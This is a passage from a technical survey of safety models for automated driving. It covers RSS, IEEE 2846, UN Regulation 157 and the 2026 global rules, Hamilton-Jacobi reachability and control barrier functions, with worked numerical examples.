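Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so RSS counts a situation as dangerous only when both gaps are unsafe. The proper response depends on which gap became unsafe last. If two cars are side by side and one drifts towards the other, the drifting car must stop drifting. If one is behind the other in the same lane, the rear car must brake. Under RSS, a driver who cuts in recklessly is therefore responsible for the danger, even though the car behind suddenly has too little room.

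Useful limits on sideways acceleration and braking are hard to find. Intel considers two cars, each 2 m wide, in the middle of adjacent lanes 3 m wide, so each is half a metre from the line. It assumes that a human driver takes two seconds to respond. If the two limits are equal, they must be below about 0.1 m/s² for the cars to pass each other without counting as dangerous. Intel estimates that a lane change at that rate would take almost 8 seconds, but in that time a car would move only 1.5 m sideways. Moving a full 3 m would take 11 seconds. Intel therefore suggests limits of 0.2 m/s² for acceleration and 0.8 m/s² for braking, at which each car needs exactly the half metre it has.

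The response time accounts for most of this. *Temporal Logic Formalisation* uses 1.5 m/s² for both sideways acceleration and sideways braking, but with a response time of 0.6 seconds, each car still needs only 0.54 m. Both sets of limits exclude the driver who swerves at 3 m/s² into the boxed-in car. Under RSS, the boxed-in car is allowed to be where it is, and the swerving driver is responsible for the crash.

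The lateral proofs are also more delicate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume for simplicity that a car can switch instantly from sideways braking to no sideways movement, and argue that a real car can cover the same distance by braking harder at first. Their proof that there are no collisions if everyone responds properly applies to lanes with the same geometry. Where roads merge or cross, the required responses can conflict, because one neighbour's route may require the ego vehicle to continue straight while another's requires it to follow a curve. Junctions therefore need further definitions based on right of way.

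### Roads and brakes that nobody knows exactly

The formula depends on the braking ability of two cars on a particular stretch of road, and neither is known exactly. Koopman and colleagues list worn or overheated brakes, cold tyres, slopes, curves and puddles among the reasons the ego vehicle may brake less well than expected. Two cars on the same road can also have different grip. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared tyre track while the ego vehicle, slightly to one side, is on ice.

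For two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the calculated required gap was about 40 m when both had good grip. It was 727 m when the rear car was on ice and the front car could brake at more than 1 g (9.8 m/s²). In some places no distance is enough, because the front car may slide through an icy valley, up the far side and back down into the car behind.

Assuming the worst everywhere would make the vehicle unusable, so Koopman and colleagues propose dividing its operating conditions into many small categories called micro operational design domains. One might be a flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph, and another a hill with patches of ice. Engineers prove the rules for the worst case within each category, and the vehicle uses the weather, maps and its own measurements to select a category. In near-freezing weather, it could switch to an icy category before reaching a bridge, even if it had detected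 no ice.

This shortens the gap in good conditions while keeping a proof for each category. The proof depends on choosing the right category, and the paper leaves the mathematics of that choice to future work. Changing the parameters by category can also make b_min larger than b_max, as with the car and the lorry, and the original formula is then insufficient.

### Causing no crash and preventing harm

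The most obvious objection to RSS is that other people do not always behave reasonably. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this, and their fifth rule is meant to cover it. If another driver fails to respond properly, the automated vehicle must take evasive action if it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. To find an evasive manoeuvre, the planner assumes that the other car will keep its current acceleration until it stops, or indefinitely if it does not stop. This assumption is sensible, but it covers only one possible path for the other car, so the manoeuvre comes with no worst-case guarantee.

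Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated some of the RSS rules into deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions. They found that RSS allows a car to facilitate crashes between other people. For example, a car that brakes repeatedly may make the driver behind it do the same, until that driver is hit from behind by a third. RSS contains no duty to prevent this because it checks only the distance between the automated car and each of its neighbours.

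A defender of RSS could correctly say that the third driver was at fault for following too closely, and could add that the chain would never form if everyone kept the required distance. But if drivers are too close 8 per cent of the time, a planner that ignores the effects of its braking will sometimes contribute to injuries for which it is not to blame. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also left out the fourth and fifth rules because they found them too vague to formalise. This is a little harsh on the fifth rule, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do define mathematically, though only for collisions that involve the ego vehicle.

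Fault and harm were also separate issues in the Cruise crash. A human driver started it, but Exponent estimated that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian.

Manufacturers also care about fault, because a clear boundary would limit their liability. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, considers this one of the model's main uses. But where to draw that boundary is a social question as much as a mathematical one. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* describes blame as "a subjective matter left for interpretation" and offers RSS as a starting point for debate.

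### A standard for reasonable assumptions

In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on what a planner may assume about other road users (IEEE, 2022). For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the reasonably foreseeable behaviours that a safety model must take into account. Developers can use RSS or another model. According to IEEE's working-group page, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

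The standard specifies less than Mobileye had asked regulators to specify. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard contains only a minimum set of assumptions about movement and leaves regulators or manufacturers to refine them. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard prescribes no conformity test and no behaviour for the ego vehicle, and does not ensure that conforming vehicles are safe with each other. For example, one manufacturer might assume that cars ahead brake at no more than 8 m/s², while another builds a car that brakes at 10 m/s². Both manufacturers could take front-car braking into account, as the standard requires, and their cars could still have the 9.5 m/s collision in the worked example. UN rules, by contrast, set numerical limits for cut-ins.

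The standard remains in force, and its working group has extended it. A companion document, IEEE 3321, appeared in April 2025 and explains how to choose and validate values for the assumptions. An amendment, IEEE 2846a, adds scenarios and types of road user. According to a status report by IEEE (2026), the approved text went on sale in May 2026 and the formal edition was due that summer. The report lists eight companies as active voting members, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, but not Mobileye or Intel.

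### What the logical foundations still lack

Hasuo treats each RSS rule as a condition that the vehicle can check now, paired with a response that keeps it safe from then on. Each pair needs an argument that the response avoids a collision if others act responsibly, and another that the response is itself responsible, so that others can rely on the vehicle in the same way. For following a car in one lane, Hasuo fully proves the first claim but argues only informally for the second, because the five common-sense rules have no exact mathematical form.

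A vehicle is provably safe if, at every moment, either the condition of some rule holds or the vehicle is carrying out a response that it began while that rule's condition held. This requires a rule for every situation the vehicle can meet. Hasuo points out that even the single-lane case takes some work to prove and that the number of scenarios is huge. An incomplete set of rules is still useful because it protects the vehicle in the situations it covers, and each rule needs to be proved only once.

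People had also written most existing proofs by hand, which makes mistakes easy in complicated scenes. Hasuo called for software that helps derive and check them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since formally verified rules for cars travelling in the same or opposite directions.

Hasuo would also like less restrictive rules. If the rules let a vehicle respond by swerving as well as braking, it can safely follow at a shorter distance. Rules could also account for what drivers know about each other's intentions, since a driver who can see a turn signal has different responsibilities from one who can't.

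The remaining gap is in perception. Every condition uses measured positions and speeds, and the proofs treat them as exact. In the worked example, suppose the ego vehicle measures the front car's speed as 30 m/s when it is really 28 m/s. It keeps a distance of 79.1 m, but the formula requires 86.4 m at the true speed. Hasuo cites early work on rules with built-in tolerance for such errors. Such a tolerance can cover a speed that is wrong by a known amount, but not a front car that the perception system misses altogether.

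## Where regulators place the limit of avoidable collisions

Regulators cannot require a planner to avoid every collision, because a car boxed in on a motorway has no manoeuvre that is guaranteed to prevent one. They must instead specify, in terms engineers can test, which collisions a vehicle must avoid. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does this numerically. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. A driver must be available to take over. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to UN treaty records. It first limited these systems to 60 km/h, but has allowed up to 130 km/h since January 2023.

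The regulation's general standard is that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The phrase does not specify who must be able to foresee and prevent them. For a few situations, the regulation uses a formula or a speed to define which collisions the system must avoid.

### A formula for cars that cut in

Suppose a slower car in the next lane moves across in front of the ego vehicle. The system must avoid a collision if the other car holds its speed, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the time to collision (TTC, the gap divided by the relative speed v_rel) is long enough. The regulation measures the TTC when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking, and the condition is

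TTC > v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The formula combines a reaction time with a braking rate. The ego vehicle does not react for the first 0.35 seconds, and the gap shrinks by 0.35·v_rel. It then brakes at 6 m/s², and the gap shrinks by another v_rel²/(2 × 6) before the relative speed reaches zero. The gap must be larger than the sum of these two distances, and dividing that sum by v_rel gives the formula.

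At a relative speed of 10 m/s, the two distances are 3.5 m and 8.3 m, so the limit is 11.8 m, or 1.18 seconds. The system must avoid a car that enters 12 m ahead, but hitting one that enters 11 m ahead would not breach this rule. At 20 m/s, the limit is 40.3 m. A later supplement to the regulation covers terminology and lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

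The condition that the other car holds its speed excludes a common danger, which is a car that cuts in and then brakes. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s, and a car at 15 m/s cuts in 11.8 m ahead and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². With the reaction time and braking rate in the formula, the ego vehicle hits it after 0.94 seconds at a relative speed of about 14 m/s. The regulation has a separate rule for a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, but that rule does not apply if the car has just cut in and left less than the minimum following distance. At 60 km/h, this minimum is 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 m.

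The rule for pedestrians is similarly narrow. When the vehicle is travelling at up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. At higher vehicle speeds, it needs only "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". The set D therefore includes pedestrians only if they cross at walking pace.

For lane changes, the regulation is more cautious. If the system detects nobody approaching in the target lane, it must assume that a car is just beyond the range of its rear sensors, travelling at 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. PassAvoid treats the edge of a robot's view in much the same way. In an ordinary lane change, the assumed car must be able to stay at least one second's travel behind the ego vehicle without braking harder than 3 m/s², if it starts braking 0.4 seconds into the manoeuvre. If the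 ego vehicle is travelling at 100 km/h where the limit is 130 km/h, its rear sensors need a range of about 81 m.

### Two model drivers

An annex to the regulation gives guidance on which collisions are preventable when another car cuts in, or when the car ahead brakes suddenly or changes lane and reveals an obstacle. A collision counts as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful human driver" would have avoided it. The annex offers two models of this driver, and both avoid collisions only by braking.

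In the first model, the driver notices a cut-in when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 7.6 m/s².

This driver can do worse or better than the formula, depending on how quickly the other car moves across. Suppose a car 1.9 m wide leaves the middle of a 3.5 m lane at a sideways speed of 1 m/s, and the relative speed is 10 m/s. To avoid a collision, the model driver needs a gap of about 13.7 m, while the formula requires 11.8 m at the same point. If the car moves across at 0.5 m/s, the driver has more time to notice and needs only about 6.5 m. In slow cut-ins, the formula therefore doesn't require an automated vehicle to avoid some collisions that the model driver would avoid.

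In the first model, a cut-in also counts as dangerous only when the TTC is below 2 seconds. Taken literally, this means the model can't avoid a much slower car, however far ahead that car pulls in. At a relative speed of 20 m/s, it would begin to react at 40 m but would need about 45 m to avoid a collision, even with the harder of the two braking values in the annex. This mattered less when the regulation covered only speeds up to 60 km/h.

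The second model is the Fuzzy Safety Model of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. It brakes gently and early. It first checks whether the other car will enter the ego vehicle's path before the ego vehicle has passed. If so, it compares the gap with two distances, one at which comfortable braking of 4 m/s² would be enough and a shorter one that would require 6 m/s². Both distances allow for the other car braking at 7 m/s². When the gap falls between these distances, the model increases its braking in proportion to the risk, which is why it is called fuzzy.

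The models start to respond at very different gaps when the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s and another car enters its lane at 15 m/s. The RSS row uses the first set of values from the section on safe distances.

| Model | Gap at which it starts to respond | Delay before braking | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in formula | 11.8 m | 0.35 s | 6 m/s² |
| Competent and careful driver | 20 m | 0.75 s | up to 7.6 m/s² |
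| RSS | 83.2 m | 0.5 s | at least 4 m/s² |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 84.8 m | 0.75 s | gentle at first, up to 6 m/s² |

In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested these four models on real cut-ins. They selected 362 cut-ins by slower cars from drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways. None had ended in a collision or come close to one, so the researchers simulated each cut-in with ten time gaps, from 2 seconds down to 0.2, for a total of 3,620 runs per model.

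All four models had a substantial number of collisions, some because the other car drove into the ego vehicle's side. The cut-in formula and the competent driver also often let the TTC fall below 1 second or came close to needing maximum braking, the formula much more often than the driver. De Gelder and Op den Camp say this is because both wait for the TTC to fall below a threshold. The collision counts don't measure how often such crashes would happen on the road, because at 30 m/s a time gap of 0.2 seconds leaves only 6 m.

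The regulation describes a cut-in with a few numbers and assumes that the other car moves at constant speed, both forwards and sideways. The researchers' main result is that some runs changed from pass to fail, or from fail to pass, when they replaced the recorded movements with simplified ones of this kind. Whether a collision counts as preventable therefore depends partly on how the test designer simplifies the other car's movement.

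A probability could replace the sharp line between preventable and unpreventable collisions. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses simulations to estimate the probability that a skilled and attentive driver could not avoid a collision. It does not settle whether its driver model is the right one.

### A global regulation with a safety case

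On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. GlobalAutoRegs lists them as Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 agreement, and UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

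As of early December 2026, the second text is still a draft. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The draft requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", a phrase the UK's Department for Transport quotes from it in *Automated Vehicles* (2026). The system must also be free of "unreasonable risk". Regulation 157 defines unreasonable risk as more overall risk than a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle poses, so in that regulation the two requirements are nearly the same.

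Manufacturers have to submit a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe enough. One claim might be that the vehicle avoids foreseeable cut-ins. The argument would explain which cut-ins are foreseeable and why the planner can handle them, and the evidence might be thousands of simulated cut-ins and a few dozen on a test track. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global text also requires an audited system for managing safety, monitoring after the vehicles are on sale, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads.

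These rules do not require a mathematical proof, although a manufacturer could offer one as evidence for a claim. They also do not rely on a formula the way Regulation 157 does for cut-ins. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts depend more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

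That leaves manufacturers to define the competent and careful driver. The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the phrase as a general, technology-neutral comparator and calls for manufacturers to explain how they apply it. They may use a model driver, a list of good driving behaviours or a combination, and the guidance treats no option as better. One company could therefore defend a planner that reacts at 20 m, while another could defend one that reacts at 85 m. The forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

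### National requirements

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish principles meant to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. In June 2026, the Department for Transport published a draft of ten principles, which the transport secretary would have to consider when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally.

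The second principle is that vehicles should "maintain control over the vehicle at all times", including during unexpected events. The draft explains this as driving smoothly, safely and stably, which is closer to a requirement for a tracking controller than to a guarantee that the vehicle will stay in controllable states. Another principle asks vehicles to predict hazards and respond to them early. Neither principle sets a numerical threshold, and the evidence can come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The department also writes that expecting no collisions at all would be unrealistic.

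It considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but left it out. Small trials would not produce enough data to show whether a vehicle met the target, accident statistics vary in quality between police forces, and the results would arrive only after the government had authorised the vehicle.

The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) and last consolidated in March 2026. The EU, the United States and China all support the new global rules, but for members of the 1998 agreement, the June vote only starts a national process. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a request for public comment, explains that each member is expected to begin adopting some or all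 of the text. A member that decides it can't must explain why in writing. The vote therefore does not by itself bind American manufacturers to the standard of a competent and careful driver.

China's representative told a UN working party in January that the country's national regulation builds on the global draft and adds "more detailed provisions", according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Whether a human standard is too low

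A computer can react faster than a person and watch every direction at once, so a human benchmark may excuse crashes that the computer could have prevented. UN Regulation 157 acknowledges that some cases that are unpreventable by human standards "may actually be preventable" by the automated system.

A system that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs a gap of only 7.3 m at a relative speed of 10 m/s, so it could avoid a collision in many cut-ins that are closer than the formula's 11.8 m. The regulation nominally covers these cut-ins too, because it requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. But it sets no numerical limit for this duty, so to enforce it, an authority has to work out what that particular system could have done.

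Some respondents to the British government's call for evidence considered the human standard unambitious, given what the technology can do. Others pointed out that a careful and competent driver is better than the average one, since the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Companies objected that nobody has defined a higher standard in measurable terms. One respondent expected overcautious automated cars to provoke human drivers into driving more aggressively.

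Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a related argument for RSS. They write that one could interpret the duty of care to mean that a car must never affect other road users, but that driving this defensively would confuse people and block traffic.

If the cut-in rule required the ego vehicle to avoid every collision, even with a car that cuts in from only 1 m ahead in the next lane, it would severely limit the ego vehicle's speed. With a reaction time of 0.35 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the ego vehicle could pass a line of slower cars at a relative speed of no more than about 2 m/s (7 km/h). For the faster system, the limit would be about 3.3 m/s (12 km/h). On a motorway with one slow lane, every automated car would have to slow down almost to the speed of that lane.

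This is a good argument against enlarging D to include every possible cut-in, but a weaker one against expecting more of the ego vehicle. A regulator could keep the same assumptions about other drivers and replace the 0.35 seconds in the formula with 0.1. At a relative speed of 10 m/s, that would lower the limit from 11.8 m to 9.3 m, and a car that can react that quickly would not have to drive any more slowly. Requiring harder braking as well would protect more people in front, but it would leave the driver behind less room to stop.

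The Department for Transport has a separate reason for not going beyond the human standard. It expects that British requirements stricter than the international ones would delay automated vehicles and the reduction in crashes it hopes they will bring. This judgement depends on how much safer the vehicles turn out to be than human drivers.

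## Computing the states from which a collision can still be avoided

The UN cut-in formula gives the smallest gap at which a collision can still be avoided in one manoeuvre, assuming the other car holds its speed. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability drops that assumption and treats traffic as a game in which the ego vehicle tries to avoid a collision and the other vehicle may do anything in D to cause one. A computer then works out which side wins from each starting state, and the controllable states are exactly those from which the ego vehicle wins.

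Hardly any drivers want to crash, but a set of states that is safe against one who does is also safe against one who is careless, drunk or looking at a phone, as long as that driver's movements stay within D.

### Solving the game backwards

The computation needs a joint state x that describes both vehicles. Collisions depend on where the vehicles are relative to each other, so x usually contains their relative position and heading, plus the speed of each. The computation also needs a safety margin ℓ(x), such as the signed distance between the vehicles' outlines, which is negative when they overlap.

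The value V(x, τ) is the smallest margin that will occur in the next τ seconds if both sides play as well as they can:

V(x, τ) = max over ego strategies, min over the other's actions, of the smallest ℓ(x(s)) for 0 ≤ s ≤ τ

If V is zero or less, the other vehicle can force a collision within τ seconds. If the margin is measured in metres, a V of −0.3 means the cars could overlap by 30 cm.

The computer starts at the end of the game, when no time is left and V is simply ℓ. It then adds one time step at a time:

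V_{k+1}(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max_u min_d V_k(x′) }

Here x′ is the state one step later if the ego vehicle applies u and the other vehicle applies d. The ego vehicle commits to u before the other vehicle chooses d, which is the cautious convention. The computer repeats the calculation until the values stop changing or the horizon is long enough.

Suppose a car is closing on a lorry at 10 m/s in a single lane. The car can brake at 8 m/s² and the lorry at 6 m/s². The margin is the gap between them. In each one-second step, the speeds change first, and then the gap shrinks at the new closing speed. The car's best move and the lorry's most dangerous move are both to brake fully, so the closing speed falls by only 2 m/s per step, to 8, 6, 4, 2 and finally 0.

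| Seconds of play | Gaps from which the lorry can force a collision |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m or less |
| 1 | 8 m or less |
| 2 | 14 m or less |
| 3 | 18 m or less |
| 4 | 20 m or less |
| 5 | 20 m or less |

At a gap of 16 m, a planner that looks two seconds ahead finds no danger, but the lorry can force a collision in the third second. The set of gaps at which the lorry can force a collision stops growing once the planner looks four seconds ahead, so the minimum safe gap is 20 m for any longer horizon.

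This answer is wrong for real cars because the long time steps let the brakes take effect before the car has moved. A car in continuous motion needs 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 m to stop, and half-second steps would give 22.5 m. Representing the states on a grid also introduces error. Liniger and Lygeros treat this error as another opponent in the game, so that the computed set is conservative.

The example also leaves out the lorry's own speed. The computer would need it as a third number in the state, alongside the gap and the closing speed, to calculate when the lorry stops. Without it, if the lorry had the better brakes, the calculated closing speed would rise at every step, and every gap would eventually count as uncontrollable.

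As the time steps shrink, the rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

max{ ∂V/∂τ − H, V − ℓ } = 0, where H = max_u min_d ∇V·f(x, u, d)

H is the rate at which V changes when both sides play their best. At every state, one of the two terms must be zero. Either the smallest margin occurs now and V equals ℓ, or it occurs later and V changes with the horizon at the rate H. The solution also gives the ego vehicle's best control for escaping, which is the u that achieves the maximum in H.

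### Why reacting enlarges the safe set

The ego vehicle can react to each move in this game, which may keep it safe where no fixed trajectory would, as with the deer between the lanes. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (Da, 2022) applies this to a fast car about to overtake a slow one in the next lane. The slow car might change lanes, so within a few seconds the region it could reach covers both lanes. A planner that needs one trajectory clear of that whole region has to stay behind, even though the slow car can't block both lanes at once.

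Da, of the company QCraft, therefore has the planner produce a strategy σ. For each future f, meaning one complete set of movements by the others, the strategy contains a trajectory σ(f). It must meet two requirements:

- **Causality.** If two futures are identical up to time t − δ, their trajectories must be identical up to time t. The delay δ is the time the car needs to notice a change.
- **Safety.** Each σ(f) must avoid collisions in its own future f. It may pass through places that are occupied in other futures.

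A car that follows such a strategy does not collide. One future, f*, will actually happen. At time t the car may be unable to tell f* from other futures that match its observations so far. The causality requirement ensures that the strategy gives the same position at time t for all of these futures, so the car is on σ(f*) without having to identify f*. The safety requirement ensures that σ(f*) is free of collisions.

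Da compared the two approaches in simulation, with 100 variations of each scenario. The strategy planner completed the overtaking manoeuvre in every run without a collision, averaging 9.9 m/s, while the single-trajectory planner never completed it and averaged 5.0 m/s. At a junction without signals, the strategy planner went first in 36 per cent of runs, compared with 12 per cent for the single-trajectory planner, and again neither collided.

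Merging into a tight row of cars was harder. The strategy planner collided in 5 per cent of runs and the single-trajectory planner in 16 per cent. Da notes that the scripted cars sometimes made unrealistic or malicious pincer movements, with one car braking while the next kept going. The theorem gives no guarantee from a state in which no safe strategy exists. It also covers only the futures that the planner considered, up to the planning horizon.

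A strategy also needs working sensors. Da concedes that a car whose sensors fail after it has made its plan can't react to anything, so only a fixed trajectory that avoids every reachable region would keep it safe, and there may not be one.

### Swapping lanes with a car that may attack

In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) tested a Hamilton-Jacobi safe set on a full-scale car with electronically controlled steering. Two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes within a short distance, as cars do when one joins a motorway and another leaves it. They averaged about 8 m/s.

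A planner with a probabilistic model of the other driver proposed a new trajectory about three times a second. A lower-level controller followed it, computing steering and drive commands 100 times a second. V was computed in advance and stored in a table, so during the drive the controller only had to look up V and its gradient. The table covered a joint state of seven numbers with about 10 million grid points. An eight-core desktop processor took about 70 hours to fill it, even though the grid was coarse, with points 2.5 m apart along the road.

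While V was above 0.05, the controller ignored the table. At or below 0.05, it could choose only commands that satisfied

min_d ∇V·f(x, u, d) ≥ 0

so that V would not fall even if the other driver did the worst possible thing. Among these commands, it chose the one that best followed the planned trajectory. Earlier systems had typically switched to the most extreme avoidance manoeuvre at this point and forgotten the plan.

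In most trials, the second car was virtual. A person steered it with a joystick, sometimes straight into the ego vehicle's path, and the ego vehicle received its exact position. In further trials at about 4 m/s, the ego vehicle used lidar to track a real one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car. The researchers measured safety by how far and for how long V was negative, and efficiency by the g-forces on the ego vehicle. Their controller was nearly as safe as one that switched to extreme avoidance, and nearly as smooth as one that only followed the plan. In simulation, a controller that assumed the other car would hold its course and speed crashed into it.

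Leung and colleagues report that the car avoided collisions, but V fell below zero in all cases, even with the extreme manoeuvre. According to the theory, this should never happen. A negative V means that the other driver could have forced a collision, so at those times the car depended on that driver not doing so.

Leung and colleagues trace the failure mainly to the computation's assumption that the wheels could turn instantly. The real steering took about two seconds to move from one limit to the other. In one trial, V dropped from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. Intervening earlier would have required a higher threshold, and one high enough to help would have made the lane swap impossible, because V was only about 0.5 when the cars were driving normally side by side.

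The same model overestimated how quickly the other car could turn, because it let that car change the curvature of its path instantly. So in simulation, the ego vehicle swerved away from a car that was only slightly off-centre in its own lane. Modelling both cars' steering more accurately would add one or two variables to the state, and the researchers thought this might require too much computation.

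In some of the faster trials, the ego vehicle also swerved out of its lanes. The researchers then simulated a wall at the roadside. When they computed a second safe set for the wall, the car did not respond to it until the last moment, then braked almost to a standstill. Limiting the car's sideways position along the whole planned trajectory gave a much smoother result. The researchers recommend such limits for fixed obstacles, since a wall makes no movements that the car must respond to.

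### Changing the planner's command as little as possible

A control barrier function gives the planner a similar kind of filter, but it starts to act earlier and more gently. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside a chosen safe set and negative outside. The filter accepts a command u only if

ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A simple choice is α(h) = γh with a positive constant γ. Then h can shrink by at most a fraction γ per second, so it may approach zero but never crosses it. Far from the boundary the condition allows almost anything, and at the boundary it forbids any further decrease.

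If the planner proposes u_plan, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_plan‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0 and u ∈ U

where U contains the commands that the vehicle can physically carry out. For many vehicle models this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve within milliseconds. *LEARN* (2025) uses such a filter on the output of a neural network that flies small drones.

The car approaching a wall at 15 m/s can brake at up to 8 m/s², so its stopping distance is v²/16, and h is the distance to the wall minus this stopping distance. With γ = 1 per second, the inequality requires braking of at least 8·(1 − h/v). At 30 m from the wall, the car need not brake at all. At 20 m, h is 5.9 m and the car must brake at 4.8 m/s² or harder. If the planner commands 2 m/s², the filter raises it to 4.8, but it leaves a command of 6 m/s² unchanged. At 14.1 m, h is zero and the car must brake at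 the full 8 m/s².

The guarantee requires an h that leaves the vehicle an acceptable command in every state of the safe set. The plain distance to the wall doesn't meet this requirement. Its rate of change is −v, whatever the brakes are doing at that instant, so at 10 m from the wall and 15 m/s the inequality becomes −15 + 10 ≥ 0, which no command can satisfy. Massiani and colleagues write that finding a valid h is often as hard as designing an optimal controller. The Hamilton-Jacobi value function can serve as h, but someone has to compute it first.

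### More than one other road user

The number of points in a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and a busy junction may contain ten road users. Adding a second human-driven car to the lane-swapping problem would add four variables: two for its position, one for its heading and one for its speed. At the same grid spacing, the table would have 13,689 times as many points (13 × 13 × 9 × 9). If the computing time grew in proportion, 70 hours would become about 109 years. The conference version, *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance Within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2020), gives 16 hours for the same grid on a slightly faster processor, which would become 25 years.

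Most methods therefore compute a safe set for the ego vehicle and one neighbour at a time, and apply a separate constraint for each neighbour. A state can lie in all of these sets and still be uncontrollable, as with the robot between the two plates of the trash compactor. The neighbours may require incompatible responses, as in the earlier example of a pedestrian 16 m ahead and another car close behind.

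Researchers have studied conflicts between safety constraints most closely in drones. *Feasibility and Singularity in High-Order Safety-Critical Control for Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) notes that constraints that are each sound can be impossible to satisfy together when the control inputs are bounded. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance*, add a condition that makes the constraints more compatible. In dense simulated traffic, this greatly reduced the number of cases in which no control input satisfied every constraint, but the method still needed a way to relax them.

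Sometimes a conflict between constraints hardly matters. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), two constraints can conflict only when the drone's thrust lines up exactly with an obstacle, and the drone can leave that position immediately. The car in the pedestrian example cannot leave the conflict as quickly, because its two constraints conflict at every distance between 14.1 and 18.75 m.

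When no command satisfies every constraint, the software still has to send one. Leung and colleagues let the controller violate the safety constraint and add a large penalty for doing so to its optimisation. This keeps the car moving sensibly, but the guarantee no longer holds in the situations where it matters most.

Vehicles that cooperate can share the task of avoiding a collision. In *Decentralized Safe Path Following for Multiple Quadrotors on Intersecting Paths* (2026), each pair of drones splits its collision constraint using two weights that add up to one, so with equal weights each drone contributes half of the avoidance. On the road, a human driver would also have to contribute a share, but the planner can't count on this because a driver who hasn't seen the ego vehicle contributes nothing.

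### Neural networks in place of the grid

A neural network can represent V without a grid. The DeepReach method picks random states and times, measures how far the network is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce that error. This makes problems with nine or more state variables practical. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning on previously collected data to approximate the safe set for a car in an emergency.

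Learning also makes it easier to change the model of how other road users behave. *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* (2026) adjusts its model of a cyclist to reflect how cyclists react to cars. The unsafe set then grows to include states in which the car is very close to the cyclist but moving much more slowly. These states pose little physical danger, but a cyclist would find them threatening.

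The most demanding road test so far is in Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*. Their network takes in eight numbers describing the vehicle, the shape of the track ahead and the available grip. At each step, the filter tries 129 possible commands. It applies the one closest to the driver's among those that satisfy a step-by-step version of the barrier inequality:

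V(next state) ≥ max{ (1 − γΔt)·V(current state), 0 }

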